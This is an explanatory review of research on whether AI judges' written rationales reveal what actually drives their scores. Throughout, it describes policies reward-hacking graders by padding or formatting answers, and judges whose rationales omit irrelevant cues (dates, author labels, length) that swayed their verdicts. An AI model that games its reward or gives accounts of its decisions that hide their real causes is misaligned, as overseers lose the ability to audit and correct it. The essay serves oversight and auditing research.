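# Whether the written rationales of AI judges reflect what drives their scores

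## What does a judge's written rationale claim about its score?

Late in the training of a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People are too slow and too expensive to grade every answer, so developers use another model for much of the grading. A generative judge is a language model that grades by writing text, usually some reasons along with a score for one answer or a choice between two. The score or choice is the judge's verdict, and the reasons are its rationale. Many researchers who build these judges regard the rationale as a safeguard, because a person who reads it should be able to notice if the model in training has learned to get high scores without answering any better. This works only if the rationale reflects what produced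 the score.

### From an answer to a reward

The older kind of grader is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number for an answer and gives no reasons. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, set out the standard way to build and use one. A model writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and a person marks the better one. From many such comparisons a second model learns to give every answer a number, $r(x,y)$, such that the gap between two numbers predicts the human choice:

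$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any gap into a probability. Equal numbers mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means that people are expected to prefer the first answer about 88% of the time. The model being trained, called the policy, then answers new prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its score minus a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

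A generative judge can replace the scalar model, but the algorithm still needs a number. When the judge marks single answers, the number can be the mark it writes, say 3 out of 5. For judges that compare pairs, Mahan and colleagues compute the reward as $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the new answer to a fixed reference answer. They get $p$ either from the judge's own word probabilities or by counting votes over repeated judgments, and their accuracy tests pooled 32 judgments per comparison. A single number can therefore rest on dozens of rationales that may conflict. The policy usually receives none of them. In *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading by checklist, training uses only the scores, not the explanations.

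Either kind of grader can reward the wrong thing. A program can check a sum or run code, but for most other tasks the grader is a proxy for what people want. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how a reward model learns to favour length if the better answers in the human comparisons also tend to be longer. A policy trained against that model then gets a higher reward for padding its answers. A feature that raises the score without improving the answer is a reward exploit, and learning such features is reward hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the true objective to fall while the trained reward rises.

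Not every flawed grader leads to that result. In the same paper's experiments, an exact checker scored every answer alongside the flawed grader. Flaws that left the ranking of answers intact did no harm. The language-model judge was harmless too, but over-generous checkers did real damage. Weak spots are still common. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs of one good and one hacked answer, covering 13 patterns of hacking, and found severe failures on particular patterns across eight reward models. A high score alone doesn't reveal whether an answer is good or exploits the grader. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a second model to flag suspect answers and cut their reward. A generative judge is supposed to offer a simpler solution, a written rationale that people can read to learn why it gave a score.

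### Where the verdict stands in the text

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on the prompt and everything already written. A judge's written reasons can therefore influence its verdict only if the judge writes them before the verdict.

If a judge gives its verdict before its reason, the reason cannot have influenced the verdict. The reason may still be accurate, as a person's later account of a snap decision may be, but it may also be a post-hoc rationalisation that fits a verdict reached on other grounds. Language models readily write such rationalisations on request, and builders of judges use them as training material. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, asked strong models to justify a preference already fixed by the data, and trained their judge on the results. When Ye and colleagues' model would not vary its choice over repeated attempts,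 they told it which answer was better and had it write a rationale to match, once with the right answer named and once with the wrong one, so the same model argued both sides of the comparison.

Many judges now write their rationale before giving a score. Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, stress that this order makes the score depend on the rationale. The order lets the rationale influence the score but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the answer under review is still in the input and the score can depend directly on that answer.

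In a hybrid format, the rationale is tied even less closely to the score. The reward model of Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, generates a critique (a rationale that lists faults and merits), and then a separate numerical layer takes the prompt, the answer and the critique and outputs the reward. In a related system from *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), the text also contains a written score. When the written scores ranked two answers in the wrong order, the final number often ranked them correctly. This improves accuracy, but in those cases the text supports a verdict that the system did not give.

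Per-criterion scoring breaks the verdict into pieces. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) the judge answers yes or no to each item on a checklist, or rubric, and writes a rationale for each answer. A fixed formula then combines them:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $k$ and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the weight of that item. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that fails only the last item scores 5/6. Nobody has to guess how the judge traded accuracy against style, because the total follows from the parts by arithmetic. Each yes or no is itself a small verdict with a small rationale, though, and the same doubt returns there. On its alignment blog, OpenAI calls human-written rubrics "interpretable and steerable by construction", which is fair: anyone can read a rubric and see what the judge ought to weigh. Whether the judge did weigh it is a separate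 matter.

In RM-R1's chat format, which looks similar, the judge writes its own criteria with percentage weights and compares the two answers under each one. It then writes the winner's name as more text, with no calculation linking that choice to the weights.

A judge built on a reasoning model writes out a long train of thought before it gives a score and a short explanation, and a reader may see only the explanation. The score may rest on grounds in the long reasoning that the explanation leaves out. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on outputs in this format from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When an output ran past 4,096 tokens (word fragments), they had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, condense the reasoning. Some of the reasoning that the R3 judges learnt to produce was therefore based on a different model's summaries.

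### The audit claim

The claim under examination is that judges that explain their scores make reward hacking easier to audit. It starts from the problem that a score alone doesn't show what it measures. Anugraha and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.6543, which could measure helpfulness, correctness, coherence, or "some opaque combination of all three". *RubricBench* (2026) says this opacity itself "invites reward hacking".

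The strongest argument for relying on rationales is that they can show what a judge rewards, which a score alone can't. A scalar reward model can give 0.6543 to both a sound answer and a padded one without indicating how they differ. A generative judge must also describe an answer's merits. If the policy learns that headings and cautious disclaimers raise its reward, the rationales will start to praise structure and caution thousands of times, and an engineer who reads a sample will see the pattern well before users complain. Individual rationales can be imperfect, because a tendency across many is enough. When the judge reasons before scoring, the text is also part of the process that leads to the verdict.

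Ye and colleagues come closest to claiming all this. They credit their judge, Con-J, with "natural interpretability" and conclude that "we can spot any possible errors made by Con-J". They had GPT-4o rate the rationales at five stages of training, from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency with the verdict. Correctness rose with training while consistency fell, which they attribute to preference data that supervised only the verdicts. Neither rating measures whether a rationale named what drove the verdict.

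Other proponents offered different kinds of evidence. Trivedi and colleagues write that rationales "offer insight into the model's reasoning process". Their evidence is that human annotators preferred the new judge's rationales 62% of the time on average, which measures how good the rationales look to a reader. Chen and colleagues report that RM-R1 learns to "faithfully follow its own criteria". They support this with one worked case about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, in which the judge gave accuracy the highest weight and then marked down the answer that listed doubtful symptoms. Anugraha and colleagues promise "more transparent and trustworthy evaluation". They had people check the training rationales for factual correctness and coherence, and the condensed versions for faithfulness to the originals, but a condensed version can be faithful to an original that misreports the cause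 of a score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), presents the claim as settled, stating that this kind of judge "exposes the rationale behind each judgment" and giving Con-J as an example. Mahan and colleagues were more reserved and left the question of reward hacking against generative judges to future work.

None of these tests changed one feature of an answer, checked whether the verdict changed, and then looked for that feature in the rationale. An experiment by Ye and colleagues did part of this. They altered a share of their training data so that the better answers in maths comparisons were also wordier or differently formatted, then tested the judge on pairs with the pattern reversed. Once the altered share passed about a third for wordiness, or a fifth for format, the judge that wrote rationales did clearly better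 than the same judge without them. So training with rationales can make a judge less biased. The experiment doesn't show whether rationales reveal the bias that remains, because it scored the verdicts and did not check what the rationales said when length or format had decided the case.

*RubricBench* raises concerns about opaque scores and also warns that generative judges, without further constraints, often fabricate critiques to justify biased judgments.

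### Four properties of a rationale

Much of this talk of transparency conflates faithfulness with plausibility, but a rationale can have one without the other. A rationale is faithful if the reasons it states are the drivers of the verdict, where a driver is a feature of the judge's input that changes the verdict when only that feature is changed. A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that produces a fluent rationale deserves credit for writing rationales, which can be useful, but not for explaining the decision.

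A rationale also makes claims about the answer that are either true or false, such as that the third line contains an arithmetic error. Plausibility is a poor guide to whether such claims are true. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges saw wrong answers with and without a plausible explanation attached. A plain explanation cut their rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points. When a plausible explanation was attached, judges accepted between 36% and 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. These figures don't directly measure how people respond to a judge's rationale, because the readers were models and the explanations came with the answers. Lastly, a rationale may match the reasons a competent human would give for the same verdict, a property that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure.

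An invented example shows how much these can differ. A user asks for the capital of Australia. Answer A reads, "The capital is Canberra, a city in the south-east of the country with several universities, many museums and large public parks." Answer B reads, "The capital is Sydney." The judge picks A and writes that A correctly names Canberra, while B names the wrong city.

Suppose we cut answer A to the single word "Canberra", making it the shorter answer, and the judge switches to B. Suppose we then restore A and swap the names of the two cities, so that the long answer is wrong, and the judge still picks it. Length is then a driver of the verdict, and correctness is not. The original rationale was therefore unfaithful, even though it was plausible, what it said about both answers was true, and a geography teacher would have given the same reason. The verdict was also right, so checking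 the judge's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Neither would fact-checking the rationale or comparing it with human reasons. A policy trained on this judge will learn to pad its answers with details such as parks and museums.

A rationale can also be a poor justification but a faithful explanation. If a judge chose answer A for its length and wrote "I chose A because it is longer," the rationale would be especially useful to an auditor because it would reveal what drove the choice.

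Real cases are usually harder to classify. Ye and colleagues give an example in which soldiers have to lay 2,000 metres of line, lay 350 metres a day for three days, and have two days left. One answer makes a subtraction error and gets 700 metres a day for the remaining days, while the other correctly gets 475. The judge, Con-J, picked the correct answer, but its rationale falsely described the wrong one as "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the error. No teacher would have reasoned that way. We can't tell whether the rationale was faithful without running the judge again with something changed. The error may have affected the verdict even though the rationale left it out, or the judge may have responded to the formatting and picked the correct answer by luck.

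### What an audit by reading needs

A reader can use a rationale to audit a score only if the rationale includes the factors that drove the score and the reader can recognise any that are illegitimate.

The Canberra judge fails the first condition because its rationales mention correct capitals but never length. This also weakens the appeal to patterns across many rationales, since even a large sample can't reveal a factor that the judge never mentions, though it would reveal one mentioned occasionally. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews earlier work that gives this concern some support. In that work, language models relied on hidden cues, which are pieces of information that should not matter, and left them out of their stated reasoning.

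The second condition can fail even when the rationale accurately reports what drove the score. Mahan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark." The other names sharks, whales and dolphins, which is one too many. A judge without special training preferred the second answer, praising it under several headings as more comprehensive, specific and detailed. Their trained judge noted that the first answer was thin but chose it because the user had asked for two. If detail drove the untrained judge's preference, as its rationale suggests, then the rationale stated the driver openly, but readers could easily overlook it because detail is a merit in most answers.

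*RewardExplainer* (2026) faces this difficulty because it aims to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. Its instructions to the explaining model list genuine improvements, such as better coverage and clarity, and shortcuts, such as unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language and a confident tone. They also ask for an account of the preference, "not which response is actually better". But items on the two lists can look much the same in an answer. An extra paragraph is coverage if the user needed it and padding if not, and the rationale may well describe it as thorough in either case. The reader has to go back to the question and the answer to tell which it was.

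## How can one find out what moves a judge's score?

To check a judge's rationale, a reader needs evidence other than the judge's own account of what affected the score. Asking the judge to explain its score again helps little, because the reply is just another rationale. Researchers can instead edit an answer and have the judge score it again, fit a statistical model to thousands of existing scores, or measure and alter what happens inside the network. These methods support different conclusions, which are easy to confuse.

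### A gap that looks like accuracy

In an invented example, a judge gives 1.0 point for a correct answer and 0.8 points for every 100 words. The engineers who use it see only the scores. In their data, correct answers average 300 words and wrong ones 200.

| Answer | Points for correctness | Points for length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 words | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Wrong, 200 words | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
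| Wrong, padded to 300 words | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The observed gap of 1.8 points between correct and wrong answers overstates how much the judge rewards accuracy, even if its rationales mention correct facts. Padding a wrong answer with 100 words of filler raises its score by 0.8 points. If the correct answers are also 100 words longer on average, correctness accounts for only 1.0 of the 1.8 points. At that rate, adding 125 words of filler raises a score as much as being correct does.

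The same mistake can occur with real data. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test set in which the very negative answers also have more typos. Comparing the average scores of negative and positive answers then measures the effect of both typos and sentiment, so sentiment can appear to have a large effect on a reward model's scores when they don't depend on it.

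A regression tries to separate such features by fitting them all at once. For the invented judge, the model would be

$$s = a + b\,c + d\,\ell$$

where $s$ is the score, $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words. If the data include some long wrong answers and some short correct ones, the fit returns $b = 1.0$ and $d = 0.8$, the judge's true rule. But if every correct answer had exactly 300 words and every wrong one exactly 200, any $b$ and $d$ that add up to 1.8 would fit equally well. No amount of such data would settle the question.

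A regression also covers only the features it includes. If long answers tend to have headings, and the judge rewards headings, length will appear to raise scores in any regression that leaves headings out. A regression shows only that a feature goes along with higher scores when the other included features are held fixed. But it needs no new judgments, so an engineer can run it on stored scores and use the result to choose which features to test by editing answers.

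The same method can show whether a judge's agreement with people is meaningful. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple predictors that saw only the surface form of two answers, such as their length and punctuation. On four public sets of comparisons, these predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, while guessing would match half. The highest figure was for human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. The designers of another benchmark, RewardBench, tried to remove the effect of length by ensuring that preferred answers were no longer than rejected ones. As a result, picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs. A judge could therefore do fairly well on such tests while responding to little besides form.

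### Editing the answer

Padding the wrong answer was an edit test: change one feature, run the judge again and compare. The easiest edit adds an irrelevant label, such as an author's name, and leaves the answer alone. Tone, detail and correctness run through the whole text, so testing them means rewriting it. Reber and colleagues define the quantity to measure as an average effect,

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\big]$$

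where $R$ is the reward for an answer to prompt $x$, and $y_1$ and $y_0$ are two versions of that answer, one with the feature and one without it, identical in every other way.

In practice only one version of a text exists, so a language model has to write the other, and it rarely changes just one thing. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change a single attribute of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos too. Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites with each other, ignoring the original. Suppose that a positive tone adds 0.5 points to a review's score and clean spelling adds 0.3. Rewriting a negative, misspelt review as a positive one also fixes the spelling, so the score rises by 0.8, which overstates the effect of tone. Rewriting the new version back to negative leaves the spelling clean, so the score falls by 0.5, which is the effect of tone alone.

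This correction assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions and that they affect the score independently of the feature under test. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model that lengthens an answer will often add facts, and one that shortens it will often drop some, so those changes don't cancel.

*RewardExplainer* uses edits to test explanations. For example, if a reward model preferred an answer because of its worked examples, removing them should lower that answer's score, and adding worked examples to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score. When GPT-4o explained the preferences of three scalar reward models, the features it named passed both halves of this test only 35% to 38% of the time. An explainer that learned from the results of such tests reached between 38% and 48%. These explanations came from an outside model that saw the answers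 and their ranking, so the figures don't measure how faithful judges' own rationales are. Clumsy edits may also have caused some failures. Even so, when a capable model gives a sensible reason for a preference between two answers, that reason appears to be wrong more often than right.

Most edit tests of judges check that the verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A judge that gave every answer 3 out of 5 would pass them all. Chen and colleagues therefore measure two rates:

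$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{the edit should not matter})$$
$$R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{the edit should matter})$$

The second rate is directly relevant to rationales. If a judge writes that it marked an answer down for overclaiming, we should believe it only if overclaiming affects its verdicts.

Chen and colleagues chose to test overclaiming. Given a scientific sentence such as "the method may improve performance in this basin", one kind of edit widens the claim to all basins, and another makes it more certain by dropping "may". A model from one developer wrote the edits, and a model from a second developer checked them mechanically. Three people then decided whether the second sentence in each pair claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which sentence had been edited. This human review keeps the study from testing models against the opinions of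 other models. It also reduced the 478 edits to 342. The AI judges came from different model families than the models that wrote and checked the edits.

None of the padding edits were among them. The model that wrote them had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look empty but assert something new. For 67% of a first batch of 46 edits, most annotators thought the claim had changed. A filter for such phrases cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely alters a claim. Length is probably the feature auditors most want to isolate, and it is one of the hardest to change by itself. The parks and museums in the Canberra answer raise the same problem, since they are padding but also true information about the city.

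For the final comparison, each of seven judges gave a graded score, and Chen and colleagues set a cut-off for each judge so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the edits that should have mattered, and the worst on 9.3%. Judges responded more often to edits that made a claim broader than to edits that made it firmer, and deleting a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time. The seven were mostly small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better. Some judges may also have noticed an overclaim but given the same mark because their scale was too coarse to register it. Such a judge could truthfully write that a claim goes too far even though the overclaim had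 not affected its score.

### When changing the stated reason changes nothing

If changing one feature and nothing else changes the verdict, that feature is a driver in that case. If the verdict stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because two features may each be enough to produce the verdict, so changing only one would leave it in place. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) works through this problem for explanations of denied requests. The denials come from written rules, not from a generative judge, so a program can compute every reason for each denial exactly.

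In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies it. The model Gemma-4-12B attributed the denial only to the assets. That explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will still turn it down because of the home.

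Arunkumar's test changes exactly the facts that an explanation names and checks whether the decision can change. Let $x$ be the applicant's case and $\Delta$ the set of named facts that the applicant may change without asking for something different. The explanation passes if

$$\exists\, y:\; y \text{ differs from } x \text{ only in } \Delta \;\text{ and }\; D(y) = \text{allow}$$

where $D$ is the decision rule. This holds exactly when $\Delta$ includes at least one fact from every separate reason for the denial. Here the assets are one reason and the home another, so only an explanation that names both will pass.

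Naming a true reason is then a poor predictor of whether an explanation passes. Arunkumar measures this with AUROC, the probability that a check ranks a random passing explanation above a random failing one, so guessing would score 0.5. Naming a true reason had an AUROC of 0.93 for denials with a single reason, among the smaller open models, but 0.49 for denials with several reasons, across 20 models. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, also rated the explanations. Its ratings of whether the reasons were correct had an AUROC of only 0.62, but its ratings of whether acting on them would work reached 0.97.

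Suppose a generative judge prefers an answer that is both longer and better formatted than its rival, and either advantage would have been enough. Shortening the answer doesn't change the verdict, and neither does removing the formatting. An auditor who tests one feature at a time will conclude that neither drove the verdict, although together they did. A rationale that named both would then fail the test, though it arguably should pass. Editing features in combination solves this, but ten suspected features already make 45 pairs. Arunkumar could read the full list of possible reasons off the rules, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

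### Reading and altering the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. Anyone with the model's weights can record these activations and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from them, without changing the model. They can also overwrite some activations partway through a run and see whether the output changes.

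Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did both on a large scale. They studied 64 open-weight models, 50 of them generative judges, on 14 datasets. Their hardest test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer in each pair is designed to look better on the surface. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The 50 judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. On the easy part of LLMBar, the same judges' median agreement was 89%. A probe trained on human labels to read the same judges' activations agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time on the adversarial pairs.

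The probe might have learned to choose the shorter answer, a rule that alone scores 0.799 on this benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and then trained the probe again. Its agreement with the human labels was still 0.686, compared with 0.507 when they shuffled the labels. On pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 0.684 and the verdicts 0.482. So the judges' activations carried some information about which answer people preferred, beyond those surface features, even where the verdicts were wrong. The 0.686 figure is the safer measure of how much, though it may be slightly too low, since removing everything correlated with length can also remove real signs of quality.

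They then intervened on 41 of the judges. They ran a pair with the two answers swapped, copied the activations at one depth from that run into the original run, and let the original run finish. In the median judge, the verdict began to flip when the activations were copied at 58% of the network's depth. A simple attempt to read the verdict from the activations didn't match the final choice until about 91% of the depth. These figures are approximate because they tested only ten depths, on 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

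Other interventions located the biases. Mukherjee and Sitaram identified a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Disabling those heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark also cut the bias by 51% on others. Length bias corresponded to a direction in the activations, a particular weighted combination of those numbers. Removing that direction changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Yet the judges agreed with people no more often afterwards, so removing the bias hadn't led them to make better use of whatever the probe had found.

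Many interpretability studies use direct logit attribution, which estimates each component's importance from its direct contribution to the final output. This takes less computation than disabling components. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the method's rankings with the effects of actually disabling components and found a correlation of only 0.31. Attribution was strongest at layer 30, while the largest causal effect was at layer 18. The results differed because the method counts only direct contributions, and 82% of the biased effect travelled indirectly, through later components. An attribution chart is therefore weak evidence of what drove a judge's score unless someone has also disabled the components and measured the effect.

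Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims. The probes establish that information about the better answer can be decoded from a judge's activations, and the interventions establish that activations influence the verdict. The study doesn't establish that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict, since information can be present in the activations without being used. The results therefore don't show that judges know the right answer and choose the wrong one. Consistent with this caution, how early an intervention could flip a judge's verdict was almost unrelated to how much the probe improved on that judge (a correlation of 0.06).

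The study bears only indirectly on rationales, because it took its measurements at the point where a judge gives its choice and did not compare them with any stated reasons. It shows that position and length can influence that choice through pathways inside the judge that an auditor can find and switch off, and the auditor can check a rationale against these findings.

The activations also do not always contain more information than the verdict. Across eight benchmarks, the probe's gain over the raw verdict correlated strongly with how well length alone predicted the human labels (a rank correlation of 0.90). Averaging the verdicts over both orders requires no labels, and the simplest probe beat that baseline by 0.30 on LLMBar and 0.16 on RewardBench 2, where surface features are badly misleading. On the other six, it gained at most 0.05, and on two of them it did slightly worse.

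The gain also vanished on two sets of answers in Indian languages that judges marked one at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, since an answer marked alone can't beat a rival by being longer. But on these sets both the judges' scores and the probe's had almost no correlation with the human scores, so the test can't distinguish a judge whose score already reflects everything it has computed from one that has computed nothing useful.

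It is also uncertain what a probe has learned to detect. In *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), three open models solved maths problems and then judged their own solutions. The paper compared probes with the probability that the judge gave to "yes, this is correct", which holds more information than a bare verdict. When a person could review only 5% of the solutions, choosing them by the probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than choosing them by that probability, across all six settings. For Gemma 3 on school-level problems, the probe caught 49% of the errors and the judge's probability caught 26%.

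When Gulati and Wunder tested each probe on the other set of maths problems, with some technical settings also changed, every probe became less accurate. In five of six cases, the judge's own probability then did better than the probe. More data of the same kind also won't settle what the probes track. Correctness and the judge's belief about correctness usually coincide, so a probe trained on correct and incorrect solutions could be tracking either. The difference matters to an auditor of rationales, because a mismatch between probe and rationale suggests that the judge wrote something it did not believe only if the probe tracks belief. If the probe tracks correctness, the mismatch may show only that it found a pattern the judge ignored.

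### Telling good from bad without naming the flaw

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had already proposed a way to measure whether models can recognise more than they state. They trained a single model to answer questions, predict whether an answer has a flaw, and write critiques, so that it would have the same knowledge in all three tasks. The model then wrote two answers to a question, and they picked the better one in two ways. The first method took the answer that the model predicted was less likely to have a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person judged which criticisms were valid and how serious they were, and the answer with the less serious valid criticisms was chosen. If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model can discriminate better than it can critique.

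The study found mixed evidence that models can detect flaws they can't put into words, though people often cite it as showing that they can. The gap between detecting flaws and describing them was positive for summaries of a passage and for 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a reading-comprehension test. For summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that the gap stayed about the same as models grew.

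A positive gap can also arise without hidden insight. As they point out, a model might recognise the writing style of someone who supplied example answers and guess that this person's answers tend to have flaws. It would then pick good answers without having found a flaw to report, and an honest rationale would have to include that guess. The measure can also favour critiques, because a model can raise an objection it has little confidence in and let the human checker decide whether it is valid.

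In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning. The models sometimes reached the correct final answer without mentioning the mistake. A direction in the activations distinguished these cases, and pushing the activations along it changed how well the models detected errors. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a probe alone would, though the models were solving problems rather than judging other models' answers.

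*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) reports the reverse. Fifteen models read pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. The most common failure was to call both notes wrong. In 70% of those failures on average, the model cited the sentence that contained the error in the faulty note. In 38%, it cited the relevant sentence in both notes, though that sentence was correct in one of them. Someone who read only the response to the faulty note would see a correct verdict supported by the right sentence, and would need the response to the other note to learn that the model objected even without the error.

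## Do judges mention the irrelevant cues that change their verdicts?

When an edit test adds an irrelevant label to an answer, such as "written in 1950", the judge's rationale is easy to check because researchers know which words to look for. In most published tests of this kind, the rationales don't mention the label even when it changed the verdict, but the figures support this much better for some judges and labels than for others.

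### Hints in multiple-choice questions

The method comes from work on models that answer questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased the prompt, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option always came first. The bias shifted the models' answers, but their step-by-step explanations rarely mentioned it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions for models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

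*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them newer, with 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Some hints cited a professor's opinion or an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and others supposedly came from the grading system or a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model chose a different option without it and the hinted option with it, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

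These rates are well above the earlier ones. Newer models don't fully explain the increase, because DeepSeek-R1's rate also rose between the two studies, from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement all contributed.

The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three detectors on the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3% with a detector that started with a search for set phrases and accepted nearly any mention of the professor. It was 53.9% with a detector that checked whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. A model can write that a professor favours option C, work through the question as if that were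 irrelevant, and still choose C because of the professor.

### Labels on the answers

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied the method to judges. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. Below each pair they added two invented labels, such as a sentence dating the first answer to 2025 and another dating the second to 1950. The judge chose the better answer and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels without moving the answers and ran the judge again.

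The verdict shift rate is how far the choices move when the labels are swapped, and the cue acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that mention the label. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first explanation in 72 of 100 pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the first explanation in 42, a shift of 30 points. The explanations stayed in the same order, so a preference for whichever comes first can't account for the difference. GPT-4o also shifted by 18 points towards explanations labelled as coming from an expert over those labelled as coming from an unknown source.

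Neither GPT-4o nor the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned a label in any rationale. Both attributed their choices to qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

Some of these labels may be reasonable evidence, since an expert's explanation is more likely to be right than a stranger's, and a recent one is less likely to be out of date. That could excuse the verdicts, at least for factual questions, but it doesn't excuse rationales that omit the labels, because a judge that sensibly trusted the expert could write that it had done so.

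The follow-up, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used the same two datasets with six judges and six families of labels: source, date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Despite the title, two of the judges mentioned some labels often. These are some of the most informative results:

| Judge | Material | Label | Verdict shift (points) | Rationales mentioning the label |
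|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Explanations | Date | 30 towards recent | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 towards recent | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Education | 74 towards educated | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Explanations | Date | 32 towards recent | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Explanations | Author's age | 17 towards older | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Explanations | Ethnicity | 3 towards white | 46% |
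| Gemma 3 27B | Explanations | Ethnicity | 0 | 25% |

The author's education appeared in 76% of Qwen3-235B's rationales about explanations but only 13% of those about stories, even though the education label moved its choices between stories by 74 points. Perhaps this is because an author's education seems like an acceptable reason to trust an explanation of how vaccines work, but not to praise a story. Checking this judge's rationales only on factual questions would therefore give a misleading picture of how often they mention the cue when it judges fiction.

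Rationales can also mention a cue that has little or no effect on the verdict. On explanations, Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in nearly half its rationales, yet swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points out of 100, which could easily be noise. The author's age moved its choices by 17 points, but its rationales never mentioned it. Someone who used the rationales to decide which bias to investigate first would wrongly choose ethnicity over age.

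These mentions are not necessarily false claims that the label influenced the verdict. The 2025 paper defines acknowledgement as citing the label as a reason for the verdict, but the 2026 paper counts any explicit reference to it. The 2026 definition would include a rationale that used the label only to identify an answer, or one that dismissed the label as irrelevant. Neither paper explains how it identified mentions of a label, and the spread between Young's detectors suggests that the choice of method can affect the results as much as the choice of judge.

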